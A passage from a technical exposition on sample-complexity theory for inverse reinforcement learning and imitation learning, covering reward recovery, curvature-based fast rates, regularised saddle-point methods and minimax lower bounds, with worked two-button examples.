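The second part of the theorem concerns behaviour cloning. For any policy $\pi$ in a class with bounded log-probabilities, $\beta\ln\pi_h(a|s)$ can be treated as a reward. The soft-optimal policy for that reward is $\pi$ itself, and the value of every state is zero, so the residuals are zero under any dynamics. Behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood is therefore min-max IRL over these rewards. At the junction, the reward built from the demonstrator is −0.38 for pressing left and −8.38 for pressing right. It reproduces the demonstrator exactly but gives the street no advantage over the path.

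### Rebuilding a reward from an estimated policy

The reward $\beta\ln\pi$ is one member of a family. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use the known fact that, in a discounted problem, the rewards for which $\pi_E$ is soft-optimal are exactly

$$R_f(s,a)=\beta\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

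with any function $f$ (subject to a finite mean square). They choose the $f$ that makes the mean square of $R_f$ smallest, averaged over the states and actions the demonstrator visits in the long run. Exactly one reward has this property, so it can serve as a target for estimation. It need not be the true reward.

Their data are also different: a single long recording of $T$ steps instead of $n$ separate episodes. The influence of the demonstrator's past states on its current state must fade at a steady rate. The mixing time $\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is the number of steps over which the distance between the state's distribution and its long-run distribution shrinks by a factor of about four. Continuous driving may satisfy this condition, but the junction does not, because the robot never leaves the street or the path once it is there.

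The method fits a policy by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty on complicated policies, and then applies the least-squares step to $\beta\ln\hat\pi$. Every policy in the class must give each action a probability of at least $\alpha$. Let $\mathcal K$ be the KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the demonstrator's states. Belomestny and colleagues show that, without a penalty, $\mathcal K$ is of order $D\,\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}/T$, up to logarithms, for a class with $D$ parameters that contains the demonstrator's policy. The recording is therefore about as informative as $T/\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}$ independent steps. Over an episode of $H$ steps that starts from the long-run distribution, the trajectory-level KL divergence is $H\mathcal K$. If the recording is as long as $n$ such episodes, this is of order $D\,\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}/n$,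 which matches the bound for separate trajectories except for the factor $\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}$.

The policy error passes into the reward error in two steps. The least-squares step is an orthogonal projection that removes the part of the reward that shaping could produce. Both the estimated and the target reward go through the same projection, and a projection never increases distances, so the mean squared reward error is at most $\beta^2$ times the mean squared error in $\ln\hat\pi$. Because no action has probability below $\alpha$, that error is in turn at most $(\ln(1/\alpha)+2)\,\mathcal K$:

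$$\|\hat R-R_{\mathrm{LS}}\|^2\;\le\;\beta^2\,\|\ln\hat\pi-\ln\pi_E\|^2\;\le\;\beta^2\Big(\ln\frac1\alpha+2\Big)\mathcal K.$$

As a check, suppose a demonstrator with a single state repeatedly chooses between two buttons and presses left 90% of the time, with $\beta=3.64$. The target reward is 0.8 for left and −7.2 for right. A learner that estimates the probability of left as 80% gets rewards of 0.50 and −4.54. With $\alpha=0.1$, the three quantities in the chain are 0.78, 0.80 and 2.1. The learned reward is off by 0.3 for left and 2.7 for right. The average gives the error for right little weight because the demonstrator rarely presses that button. That error matters if the reward is later used where right becomes the sensible choice.

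The guarantee gets worse as the temperature $\beta$ falls. If action values differ by up to $\Gamma$, then $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about $\Gamma/\beta$, and with all factors included, the bound on the squared reward error grows like $1/\beta$.

For nonparametric policies that vary smoothly with a $d$-dimensional state, Belomestny and colleagues use neural networks as the policy class and get a squared reward error of order $T^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, where $s$ is the number of derivatives of the action values. With $s=2$ and $d=4$ the squared error shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. All these bounds assume that the learner can compute the projection exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's long-run distribution. If the learner estimates both from data, the bound has separate additional terms for the errors from approximating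 the transitions, from using the estimated policy inside the projection, and from the iterative solver.

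## Faster rates from the curvature of the loss

Every bound on min-max IRL so far has shrunk like $1/\sqrt n$, the rate at which feature averages converge. Under deterministic transitions, however, entropy-regularised min-max IRL picks the same reward as maximum likelihood, and the squared Hellinger distance between the maximum-likelihood policy and the demonstrator's is of order $1/n$. Part of this gap arises because the proof of the slower bound ignores the curvature of the loss, and the main theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour removes that part. The rest remains because the two bounds concern different quantities, as a problem with two buttons will show.

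### Sampling error tilts the loss

Suppose the reward is $r_\theta=\theta\cdot\phi$, with $d$ features and weights $\theta$ of length at most $B_\theta$. Entropy-regularised min-max IRL minimises

$$\hat L(\theta)=J^*_\beta(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi_E,$$

where $J^*_\beta(\theta)$ is the best achievable score under $r_\theta$, entropy bonus included. With unlimited data, the true feature expectations $\phi_E$ would replace the average $\hat\phi_E$; call that loss $L$. A learner that knows the dynamics can compute $J^*_\beta$ without any demonstrations, so the data enter only through the last term. Writing $\Delta=\hat\phi_E-\phi_E$ gives

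$$\hat L(\theta)=L(\theta)-\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

Sampling error therefore tilts the loss and leaves its curvature untouched. Let $\theta_*$ minimise $L$ and $\hat\theta$ minimise $\hat L$. Since $\hat L(\hat\theta)\le\hat L(\theta_*)$,

$$L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta_*)\le(\hat\theta-\theta_*)\cdot\Delta.$$

If a proof does not use curvature, it bounds $\hat\theta-\theta_*$ by the width of the reward class, so its bound on the product of $\Delta$ and $\hat\theta-\theta_*$ shrinks only as fast as $\Delta$, like $1/\sqrt n$. On a curved loss, however, adding a small linear term moves the minimum only a little, so $\hat\theta-\theta_*$ also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the product shrinks like $1/n$.

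The left-hand side is $\beta$ times the increase in KL divergence from the demonstrator's trajectories when the learner uses $\hat\theta$ instead of $\theta_*$.

### Curvature as sensitivity of behaviour

The slope of $J^*_\beta$ at $\theta$ is the vector of feature expectations of the soft-optimal policy for $\theta$. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $M(\theta)$, is therefore the rate at which those feature expectations respond to a change in the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also write it as an average over the soft-optimal policy's own trajectories:

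$$M(\theta)=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E\big[ZZ^\top\big],\qquad Z=\sum_{h=1}^H\big(Q^\phi_h(s_h,a_h)-V^\phi_h(s_h)\big).$$

$Q^\phi$ and $V^\phi$ are value functions with the features in place of the reward, so $Z$ sums how much each chosen action changes the expected feature totals. A policy whose actions vary in ways that change a feature's expected total is also sensitive to that feature's weight. The Hessian equals $\beta$ times the Fisher information, which measures how much information one trajectory contains about $\theta$.

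At the junction, with $\beta\approx3.64$ and a single weight, for the street, $Z$ is 0.8 after a left press and −7.2 after a right press. Its mean square is 5.76, so $M=5.76/3.64=1.58$. Raising the street's reward from 1 to 1.1 would add about 0.16 steps on the street per episode.

The loss may have no curvature in some directions. If the junction's reward has one weight for the street and another for the path, raising both by the same amount adds a constant to every episode's reward, so behaviour does not change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these flat directions are the same at every $\theta$ and are exactly the weight changes that leave the soft-optimal trajectory distribution unchanged. The data cannot determine the weights along these directions, and the theorem applies to the remaining ones.

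### A thousand presses of two buttons

In a one-step problem with one state and temperature $\beta=1$, button A gives reward $\theta$ and button B gives reward 0, so the soft-optimal policy presses A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A demonstrator who presses A 90% of the time is soft-optimal for $\theta_*=\ln9\approx2.20$. The loss is $\ln(1+e^\theta)-0.9\,\theta$, and its curvature is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at $\theta_*$.

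After 1,000 demonstrations, the recorded share of A presses typically differs from 0.9 by $\Delta=0.3/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.0095$. This tilt moves the minimum by $0.0095/0.09\approx0.105$ and raises the loss by about $0.0095^2/(2\times0.09)\approx0.0005$. If the class allowed weights from −4 to 4, the argument without curvature would bound the increase in loss by $8\times0.0095=0.076$, about 150 times as much.

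### From a parabola to the real loss

The calculation above treats the loss as a parabola, which has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of the real loss varies, and with two buttons it falls from 0.25 at $\theta=0$ to 0.018 at $\theta=4$. A proof has to show that the curvature stays well above zero between $\theta_*$ and $\hat\theta$.

The tool for this is pseudo-self-concordance, a condition that limits the third derivative of a loss by a multiple of its second. Logistic regression satisfies it automatically. *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018) uses it to find the sample size at which classical large-sample formulas become reliable. In IRL the condition follows from the formula for $M$. The second derivative of $J^*_\beta$ in a direction $\xi$ is the average of $(\xi\cdot Z)^2/\beta$, and differentiating again in a direction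 $\zeta$ gives the average of $(\xi\cdot Z)^2(\zeta\cdot Z)/\beta^2$. Since the length of $Z$ is at most $B_A$, the extra factor $(\zeta\cdot Z)/\beta$ is at most $B_A\|\zeta\|/\beta$ in absolute value. Moving the weights by a distance $\rho$ therefore changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most $e^{\rho B_A/\beta}$.

Let $M_*=M(\theta_*)$, let $\lambda_*$ be its smallest eigenvalue, and measure distances between weights by $\|x\|_{M_*}=\sqrt{x^\top M_*x}$, which counts a change in proportion to its effect on behaviour. Within the ellipsoid

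$$\|\theta-\theta_*\|_{M_*}\le\rho_*=\frac{\beta\sqrt{\lambda_*}}{B_A},$$

the curvature stays within a factor $e$ of its value at $\theta_*$. In the two-button problem $B_A=1$ and $\rho_*=0.3$, so the region covers all weights within 1 of 2.20. The policies in it press A between 77% and 96% of the time, and the curvature runs from 0.18 down to 0.038.

The proof then uses the fact that both weight vectors are minimisers. Moving from $\theta_*$ towards $\hat\theta$ cannot lower $L$ to first order, and moving from $\hat\theta$ towards $\theta_*$ cannot lower $\hat L$. Adding these two first-order conditions, and using the tilt formula, gives

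$$(\hat\theta-\theta_*)\cdot\big(\nabla L(\hat\theta)-\nabla L(\theta_*)\big)\le(\hat\theta-\theta_*)\cdot\Delta\le\|\hat\theta-\theta_*\|_{M_*}\,\|\Delta\|_{M_*^{-1}}.$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Inside the ellipsoid, stable curvature makes the left-hand side at least $(1-1/e)\,\|\hat\theta-\theta_*\|^2_{M_*}$. Dividing by $\|\hat\theta-\theta_*\|_{M_*}$ leaves

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_*\|_{M_*}\le1.58\,\|\Delta\|_{M_*^{-1}},\qquad L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta_*)\le1.58\,\|\Delta\|^2_{M_*^{-1}}.$$

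The norm on $\Delta$ divides by curvature where the norm on the weights multiplies by it, so an error in a feature average counts for more if behaviour hardly responds to that feature. The vector Bernstein inequality, used earlier for ordinary feature averages, bounds this norm too. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\Delta\|_{M_*^{-1}}\le\sqrt{\frac{2d_*\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{4B_\phi\ln(2/\delta)}{\sqrt{\lambda_*}\,n},\qquad d_*=\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma M_*^{-1}\big),$$

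where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature totals.

The argument so far assumes that $\hat\theta$ lies inside the ellipsoid. To find when this holds, let $x=\|\hat\theta-\theta_*\|_{M_*}$. Without the assumption, the same steps give $\rho_*(1-e^{-x/\rho_*})\le\|\Delta\|_{M_*^{-1}}$. The left-hand side grows with $x$ and reaches $0.63\rho_*$ at the edge of the ellipsoid, where $x=\rho_*$. So if the tilt $\|\Delta\|_{M_*^{-1}}$ is smaller than $0.63\rho_*$, the estimate must be inside. For the two buttons, a recorded share of A presses within 5.7 percentage points of 90% guarantees this.

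### The theorem and its minimum sample size

The steps combine into Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.4. The number of demonstrations must be at least of order

$$n\gtrsim\frac{B_A\ln(1/\delta)}{\beta\lambda_*}\max\Big\{\frac{B_A\,d_*}{\beta},\,B_\phi\Big\}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constants,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_*\|^2_{M_*}\lesssim\varepsilon_n,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_{\hat\pi})\lesssim\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_{\pi_*})+\frac{\varepsilon_n}{\beta},$$

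$$\varepsilon_n=\frac{d_*\ln(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B_\phi^2\ln^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda_*n^2},$$

where $\pi_*$ is the soft-optimal policy for $\theta_*$. The theorem allows misspecification: if no reward in the class reproduces the demonstrator, the learner still approaches the best available policy at the fast rate, and the remaining mismatch enters as a KL divergence. The largest probability ratio between demonstrator and model, which can make the maximum-likelihood bound vacuous, does not appear.

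The effective dimension $d_*$ is the sum, over directions in feature space, of the sampling noise divided by the curvature. If the model is well-specified and the transitions are deterministic, the noise in the feature totals equals $\beta M_*$, so $d_*=\beta d$. Dividing the excess loss by $\beta$ gives the excess KL divergence, which is of order $d/n$ at any temperature. A lower bound in the same paper matches the rate for the weights up to logarithmic factors. Classical statistics already gives $d_*/(2n)$ as the average excess loss in the limit of large samples, and the theorem adds how many samples are enough.

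For the two buttons, $d_*=0.09/0.09=1$. With the constants from the proof and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires at least 821 demonstrations. With 1,000, it guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.029. Actually, 95% of datasets of this size give an excess below 0.002, and about 60 demonstrations are enough for the estimate to land in the ellipsoid 95% of the time. The theorem has the right rate and the right dependence on dimension, but its bound on the excess loss is about fifteen times too large here.

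Min-max IRL has an advantage over the estimators that Ostrovskii and Bach study. In logistic regression, the data determine both the slope and the curvature of the sample loss, so the sample has to be large enough to estimate both accurately. The curvature of the min-max loss comes from the known dynamics, so it has no sampling error.

### Why the plain reward gap stays slow

The learner in the two-button problem presses A with exactly the recorded share of A presses. If the true reward is $\ln 9$ for A, each percentage point in that share is worth 0.022 in reward. The two measures of error scale very differently:

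| Demonstrations | Typical error in the share of A | Average excess regularised loss | Typical size of the plain reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.0030 | 0.00005 | 0.0066 |

A learner that presses A 91% of the time earns 0.0220 more reward than the demonstrator, but its choices have 0.0225 less entropy, so its regularised score is only 0.0006 lower. At 89% it earns 0.0220 less reward and has 0.0214 more entropy. The demonstrator's policy maximises the regularised score, so small departures from it lower that score by only a second-order amount. It does not maximise the plain reward, since always pressing A would earn more, so small departures can raise or lower the reward by a first-order amount.

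The gap is positive in about half of all datasets and exceeds 0.034 in one out of twenty. Its average is zero because the recorded share is right on average. This is consistent with an older result that Zhou and colleagues highlight: in problems with few states, the expected imitation gap shrinks like $1/n$ even if the demonstrator is stochastic. This cancellation between positive and negative gaps cannot improve a guarantee that has to hold with high probability.

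The fast rate applies directly when the goal is to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, including its mistakes. If only reward matters, converting the KL bound into a bound on the reward gap takes a square root, which removes the advantage unless the demonstrator is close to deterministic.

### Low temperatures and rare situations

The minimum sample size depends on $\lambda_*$, which can be extremely small. Keep the two buttons, let A pay exactly 1 more than B, and lower the temperature:

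| Temperature $\beta$ | Demonstrator presses A | Minimum sample size ($\delta=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 380 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 700 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1.6 million |

The requirement grows roughly like $e^{1/\beta}$ because a demonstrator that almost never errs gives almost no information about how much better A is. At $\beta=0.1$, 96% of datasets of 1,000 demonstrations contain no B press. The estimated weight then lies at the edge of the allowed set, far outside the ellipsoid. Imitation is still easy, since the learner always presses A and does slightly better than the demonstrator, but the theorem does not apply because it also guarantees an accurate reward. In the analysis by Belomestny and colleagues, the same obstacle appears as a required minimum probability for every action.

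Exponential growth of this kind can be real and not just an artefact of the proof. Ostrovskii and Bach recount a 2014 lower bound for logistic regression, the statistical model behind the two-button problem. If an adversary chooses the data distribution, any learner that predicts with a linear score gets only the slow rate until the sample size is exponential in the range of possible scores. In IRL, that range grows like $1/\beta$. The bound does not apply to learners that can predict in other ways, but the analogue in IRL would be learning a policy that no reward in the class induces, which does not help if the aim is to recover a reward. For less adversarial data, Ostrovskii and Bach find moderate sample size requirements.

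Rare situations have a similar effect. Suppose one episode in a thousand starts in a second state with its own pair of buttons and its own weight, and the demonstrator presses A 90% of the time there too. The smallest curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.00009, and the minimum sample size rises from 821 to about nine million. The effective dimension also rises, from 1 to 11, although there are only two weights. This is partly because min-max IRL matches totals. If the second state comes up twice in 1,000 episodes and the demonstrator presses A both times, the recorded average for that feature is 0.002. No policy can exceed 0.001, so the loss again pushes the weight towards the edge.

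That weight matters little in the same environment because the state is so rare, and errors in the weight barely change the curvature-weighted norm. A second version of the theorem uses this to remove the minimum sample size, but its bound on the excess KL divergence is larger by a factor of up to $1+2B_AB_\theta/\beta$. With 100,000 demonstrations, far fewer than nine million, and weights of length up to 4, it limits the excess KL divergence to 0.017.

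### Noise from the environment

When transitions are random, the demonstrator's feature totals vary for two reasons, its own choices and the environment's luck. The covariance matrix splits accordingly into two parts, and in the well-specified case

$$d_*=\beta d+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\mathrm{dyn}}M_*^{-1}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ is the part that comes from the environment. (A random starting state counts as luck too, which is why the rare state above raised $d_*$.) At the junction, the total variance of 14.76 consists of 5.76 from the choice of button and 9 from the slips, so $d_*=2.56\beta$. This is the origin of the factor 2.6 by which min-max IRL needed more demonstrations than maximum likelihood. If the steering slipped 40% of the time and the demonstrator still pressed left in nine episodes out of ten, the factor would be 68. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general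 ceiling is $d_*\le B_\phi^2/\lambda_*$.

Maximum-likelihood IRL ignores the randomness of the environment's transitions and has an effective dimension of $d$ in the well-specified case. It would be better than the min-max estimator if it could be computed reliably, but its loss need not be convex when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable, even for small tabular problems. One compromise, based on classical statistics, is to start from the min-max solution, which is easy to compute, and take one Newton step on the likelihood. In the limit of large samples, one step from a good enough starting point is known to recover the full efficiency of maximum likelihood. A finite-sample version would have to show that the curvature of the sample likelihood is close to its true value, which Schlaginhaufen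 and Kamgarpour leave to future work.

Even the convex loss can take many rounds to minimise. Averaging the rewards from $K$ rounds of the game, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do, leaves an optimisation error of order $1/\sqrt K$ and does not use the curvature that produced the fast statistical rate. Bringing this error below a statistical error of order $1/n$ takes on the order of $n^2$ rounds, or a million for 1,000 demonstrations, before constants.

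### Curvature on both sides of the game

Zhou and colleagues do use curvature in the optimisation, and they put more of it into the problem. Their learner doesn't know the dynamics and runs one episode in the environment per round. The policy player pays a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, which is equivalent to the entropy bonus if the reference chooses uniformly at random. The reward player pays a quadratic penalty, so that the objective becomes

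$$\mathcal L(\pi,r)=J^\beta_r(\pi_E)-J^\beta_r(\pi)-\frac\alpha2\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(\omega\,\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\big[r_h^2\big]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[r_h^2\big]\Big).$$

The strength $\alpha$ is positive, and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between places the demonstrator visits and places the learner visits.

The reward penalty limits what the reward player can gain from chance patterns in the demonstrations. If noise of size $s$ lets the player gain $su$ by changing the reward by $u$, the penalty is about $\alpha u^2/2$, so the net gain is at most $s^2/(2\alpha)$. With $s$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, this is of order $1/n$. The policy penalty similarly limits planning errors: the harm from a wrong estimate of an action's value is proportional to the square of the error, divided by $\beta$. The learner reuses the same demonstrations in every round, so the later rewards depend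 on them, which complicates the analysis. Zhou and colleagues handle this dependence by bounding the error for every pair of rewards in a cover before substituting the rewards that the algorithm chose.

Their result, up to logarithms and for fixed $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\omega$, is

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\mathcal L(\bar\pi,r)-\min_\pi\mathcal L(\pi,\bar r)\;\lesssim\;\frac1K+\frac1n,$$

where $\bar\pi$ picks one of the $K$ policies at random for each episode and $\bar r$ is the average reward. It holds for stochastic demonstrators and for any convex reward class of controlled size, linear or not. It also assumes that the learner's class of value functions is rich enough to contain the result of every planning step. The number of demonstrations grows in proportion to the horizon, but the number of episodes contains a factor $H^5$.

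The left-hand side is the regularised saddle-point gap: how much the two players together could still gain by deviating, in a game that includes both penalties. A value of zero means the learner has solved the penalised game, whose solution is generally not the demonstrator's policy. Suppose, in the two-button example, that $\alpha=\beta=1$, $\omega=\tfrac12$, the reference policy is uniform and all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Even with unlimited data, the saddle-point policy presses A only 72% of the time, while the demonstrator presses it 90% of the time. The penalty on the reward weakens the pressure to match the demonstrator, and the penalty on the policy pulls the learner towards the uniform reference policy. If the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the regularised gap is zero but the imitation gap is 0.18.

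If $r^*$ is in the class, dropping the penalties from the objective gives

$$J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\bar\pi)\le\text{regularised gap}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\frac{\alpha H}{2},$$

where the KL divergence adds up over the steps of the demonstrator's episodes. Smaller penalties reduce the last two terms, but the regularised gap contains terms of order $1/(\alpha n)$ and $1/(\beta K)$, which then grow. The best balance in this bound sets $\alpha$ near $1/\sqrt n$ and $\beta$ near $1/\sqrt K$, and the imitation gap is back to the slow rate in both demonstrations and episodes. Zhou and colleagues state the restriction themselves: their rates do not contradict the known lower bounds of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for stochastic demonstrators, because those concern the imitation gap without regularisation.

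## Lower bounds on the number of demonstrations

An upper bound shows that a certain number of demonstrations is enough for one particular method, while a minimax lower bound applies to all methods. It states that, for a given family of problems, every learner, whatever its computing power, has a gap above $\varepsilon$ with more than the allowed probability on at least one problem unless $n$ exceeds a certain number. The hard problem has to depend on the learner, because for any single problem there is a learner that ignores the data and always outputs the right policy.

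Some well-known lower bounds are weaker than this. In a 2010 example by Ross and Bagnell, a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step loses about $\varepsilon H^2$. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* notes that behaviour cloning has no gap in this example after a single demonstration. The example shows how large the loss can be at a given error rate, but not how many demonstrations a learner needs.

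### Two demonstrators that look alike

The simplest lower bound uses one state, one step and two actions, A and B. In the first case, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, and the demonstrator chooses A with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. In the second case, the actions swap roles. The learner knows both cases but not which one it is in.

A learner that presses A with probability $q$ has a gap of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon-q$ in the A-world and $q-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the B-world. The gap is below $\varepsilon$ in the A-world only if $q>\tfrac12$, and in the B-world only if $q<\tfrac12$. Any learner that succeeds in both worlds can therefore be used to test which world produced the data.

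No test can do this reliably with few demonstrations. The probability that a test answers "A" differs between the worlds by at most the total variation distance between the two datasets' distributions, so its two error probabilities add up to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$. If both are at most $\delta$, then $\mathrm{TV}\ge1-2\delta$. The squared total variation is at most the squared Hellinger distance, which for $n$ independent demonstrations is at most $n$ times its value for one. For one press that value is $2-2\sqrt{1-4\varepsilon^2}\approx4\varepsilon^2$. Combining these facts gives

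$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{(1-2\delta)^2}{4\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the lower bound is about 2,000 demonstrations. A simple learner that always presses the button seen more often in the data needs about 6,800, which is within a factor of 3.5 of the bound. The rate is slow because halving $\varepsilon$ halves the reward at stake but quarters the evidence from each press.

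The $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound applies only to guarantees that must hold with high probability. When gaps are averaged over datasets, positive and negative ones can cancel, as in the earlier two-button problem.

### Fano's method

Fano's method uses many candidate worlds to show how the number of demonstrations required grows with the number of reward features $d$. Two worlds cannot show this, because a single bit of information is enough to tell them apart. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply Fano's method to entropy-regularised IRL with linear rewards and show that no estimator of the reward weights can beat the fast rate.

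Their lower bound is local. Fix a weight vector $\theta_0$ and any neighbourhood around it, however small, and tell the learner both. The demonstrator is soft-optimal for some weights $\theta_E$ in that neighbourhood. For every estimator $\hat\theta$ and all sufficiently large $n$, some choice of $\theta_E$ gives

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_E\|^2_{M(\theta_E)}\;\ge\;c\,\frac{\beta d}{n}\quad\text{with probability at least }\tfrac12,$$

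where $M$ is the curvature matrix of the loss. The proof has four steps.

1. **Packing.** Take the ellipsoid of radius $16s$ around $\theta_0$, measured in the curvature norm, and keep adding points that are at least $2s$ from all earlier ones until no more fit. Balls of radius $2s$ around these points then cover the ellipsoid, so by comparing volumes there are at least $(16s/2s)^d=8^d$ of them.
2. **Information.** Draw one of these candidates at random and generate $n$ demonstrations from it. The mutual information measures how much the data reduce the uncertainty about which candidate it was. It is at most the average KL divergence from the candidates' datasets to the dataset that $\theta_0$ would generate. Close to $\theta_0$, each demonstration contributes at most $(e-1)(16s)^2/\beta$. Choosing $s^2$ as a small multiple of $\beta d/n$ keeps the total at or below $d/4$ bits.
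3. **Fano's inequality.** Naming one of $8^d$ candidates takes $3d$ bits. Fano's inequality states that any guess is wrong with probability at least one minus the ratio of (information + 1 bit) to the bits required. Here that is $1-\frac{d/4+1}{3d}$, which is never below 7/12.
4. **Decoding.** An estimate within $s$ of the true candidate is closer to it than to any other candidate, so rounding to the nearest one would identify it. Since identification fails with probability at least 7/12, the estimate must be at least $s$ away that often.

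The constant is tiny, $c\approx1/6{,}900$. In the two-button problem of the previous section, with 1,000 demonstrations, the theorem guarantees a squared error above $1.4\times10^{-7}$ half of the time. The actual squared error is typically near 0.001, and the upper bound is about 0.05. The two theorems agree on how the error scales with $n$ and $d$, but they constrain its size only loosely.

The upper and lower bounds have the same rate up to logarithmic factors if some reward in the class reproduces the demonstrator and the transitions are deterministic, because the effective dimension $d_*$ in the upper bound then equals $\beta d$. Random transitions raise $d_*$ but leave the lower bound unchanged. Part of the resulting gap may be avoidable, because the lower bound also applies to maximum-likelihood estimators, whose effective dimension does not grow with the environment's randomness.

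### The variance of the return

The two-button bound also depends on how much the demonstrator's total reward varies. Suppose the buttons appear in only one episode out of ten, and every other episode gives a reward of 0.5 whatever the agent does. To gain 0.01 on average from favouring the better button, the demonstrator must now press it 60% of the time when the buttons appear, instead of 51%. This stronger preference is easier to detect, so the number of demonstrations required falls from about 2,000 to 200, even though only a tenth of them show the preference. The variance of the return falls by the same factor, from 0.25 to 0.025.

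In general, a learner needs on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, where $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the demonstrator's return and the total reward per episode is at most 1. Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this dependence, and that querying the demonstrator during training does not help without further assumptions on the policy class. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives a lower bound of the same order for learners that can also interact with the environment without seeing rewards. Interaction helps little here because, as in the two-button problem, a learner gains no information by pressing a button if it cannot see the reward. Ignoring constants and other logarithms, the paper's algorithm needs $\ln|\mathcal R|$ times as many demonstrations as this lower bound, or about 7 times as many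 for 1,000 candidate rewards.

If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, the standard deviation of the return can be of order $H$, so the required number of demonstrations becomes $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Foster and colleagues show that this quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case when demonstrators are stochastic, even if the same policy applies at every step. For deterministic demonstrators, their lower bound is only $H/\varepsilon$.

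The two-button problem also leads to the case of a deterministic demonstrator. If the buttons appear in only a share $2\varepsilon$ of episodes, $\varepsilon$ is at stake only if the demonstrator presses the better button every time. The learner can then identify the world from a single press, so it only has to wait for the buttons to appear, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ episodes.

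### States missing from the data

With a deterministic demonstrator, a learner that has seen a state once knows what to do there, so its errors come from states that the data do not contain. A state that occurs with probability $p$ at a given step is absent from all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$. It therefore adds $p(1-p)^n$ on average to the missing mass, the total probability of the unseen states. This contribution is largest near $p=1/n$, where it is about $0.37/n$, because more common states are rarely missing and rarer ones add little when they are. With $|S|$ states, the average missing mass at each step is at most $0.37\,|S|/n$.

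Behaviour cloning errs only in states missing from the demonstrations, and each error loses at most the reward from the rest of the episode. Summing these losses over $H$ steps gives an average gap from the expert of order $|S|H^2/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves this bound and shows that no learner can do better.

The hard problem has many rare states and one common state, and the state is redrawn at every step. In each state, the demonstrator's action gives a reward of 1 and continues the episode, while any other action leads to a dead end with no reward. With ten rare states, two actions, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, the learner meets an unseen state in about 0.37% of steps and guesses wrong there half of the time. On average, it loses about 8.7 out of a possible total reward of 100. With 200 steps, it loses about 33, nearly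 four times as much.

Letting the learner query the demonstrator during its own episodes does not lower this bound. A learner that departs from the demonstrator's advice enters the dead end, where further advice is useless, and one that follows the advice collects an ordinary demonstration. Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal does not lower the bound either, because the demonstrator in this problem is already optimal.

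For stochastic demonstrators, the same paper bounds the average gap by the same rate times $\ln n$. In the proof, the learner plays the action from the first demonstration that visited each state, which earns the same average reward as playing each action with its recorded frequency. If the learner could ask the demonstrator what to do in states that no demonstration visited, its average gap would be zero, so the gap comes only from those states. This $1/n$ rate bounds the average over datasets, so it is compatible with the $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound.

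### What knowledge of the transitions can save

A learner that knows the transitions can plan its way back after a wrong guess, but it still cannot know which action the demonstrator would have taken in an unseen state. Suppose each episode stays in its start state, and only the demonstrator's action gives reward there. If the start state does not appear in the data, the learner guesses at every step and loses half of the total reward on average. This gives a lower bound of order $|S|H/n$. With the numbers above, the loss is 0.18 points instead of 8.7.

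The paper's algorithm for known transitions, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies every action recorded in one half. For states that do not appear in that half, it chooses actions so that the distribution of episodes passing through them matches the other half. At most about $|S|t/n$ of episodes have met such an unseen state by step $t$, so the learner has to match only a small part of the distribution. Estimating a part with total mass $m$ over $|S|$ states from $n$ samples has an error of about $\sqrt{|S|m/n}$, which here is $|S|\sqrt t/n$. Summed over all steps, the error is of order $|S|H^{3/2}/n$. Maximum likelihood over policies cannot make this correction, because all policies that copy the recorded actions have the same likelihood.

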